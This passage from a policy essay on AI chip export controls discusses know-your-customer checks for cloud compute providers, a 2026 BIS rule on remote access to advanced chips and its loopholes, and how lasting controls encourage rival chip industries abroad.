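A government can also make cloud companies find out who is using their chips, wherever the chips are. Egan and the researcher Lennart Heim proposed this in 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require checks on anyone renting enough compute to develop a frontier model, similar to the identity checks banks have to do on their customers. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. They could also cut off a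 customer at any time, which a chipmaker can't do after selling a chip.

For years, US export law did not cover this kind of rental. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that Nvidia couldn't legally ship to Shanghai.

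The November rule restricts such rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would be about 48 times the limit even if they were no better than H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts chips that only recommend products or content to users, which might cover some of ByteDance's work for TikTok.

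Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later takes on a restricted customer.

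A Chinese lab might still rent chips through a front company, though the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. The lab could also rent 700 chips from each of twenty unconnected data centres. BIS could count the data centres as a single site if the lab linked them to train one large model, but the lab could instead use them separately to run finished models.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The US government issued the rule on its own, but enforcing it depends on data centres abroad, and their governments may object to them sharing customer records.

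Customer checks barely change the leakage rate, because a refused chip can still go to Johor, where a data centre can rent it to a Thai bank. The checks reduce the risk at the new site by making it harder for someone dangerous to use the chip unnoticed. The November rule does this only for customers from embargoed countries, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would cover any large developer. Neither helps much with a lab that owns its chips rather than renting them, so laws that apply to developers matter more for such a lab.

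### Rival chip industries

Purser warns that long-lasting export controls push other countries to develop their own chips and use the ones they have more efficiently. Much of this effect has already happened in China, because the United States has been tightening its controls since October 2022. Yet in 2025 Chinese companies were still flying hard drives to Malaysia to use Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese chips were a poor substitute. China also makes too few chips to export many.

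Controls on other countries give buyers and chip designers there more reason to look for suppliers outside American control. A Brazilian cloud company that can't count on an American licence has a reason to order from Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare. The November rule also requires chip factories to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. This makes it harder for a country to avoid the controls by designing its own chip and paying TSMC to make it. But designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorised. Unless BIS approves them individually, they have a reason to look for factories outside American control.

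BIS has also tried the opposite approach, setting conditions in January 2026 for selling some chips to China, including that the exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers (BIS, 2026). Such sales may reduce Chinese demand for Huawei's chips, but they also give China more computing power now.

Sanders's export clause would probably encourage rivals the most, because it would cut off American allies as well. The Netherlands already makes the chipmaking machines, and South Korea the memory, for which China has to find substitutes. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to these two countries, they would have a reason to work with Japan and Taiwan on chips that don't need American technology. A government that wants to stop refused chips from moving would do better to get these countries' agreement first.

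The length of the controls also affects whether investors fund competing chip factories. Even TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new generation of chips to full output. A two-year restriction would end before a new competitor could catch up, so few investors would pay for its factories. Sanders's bill has no end date, which gives investors a better reason to fund them.
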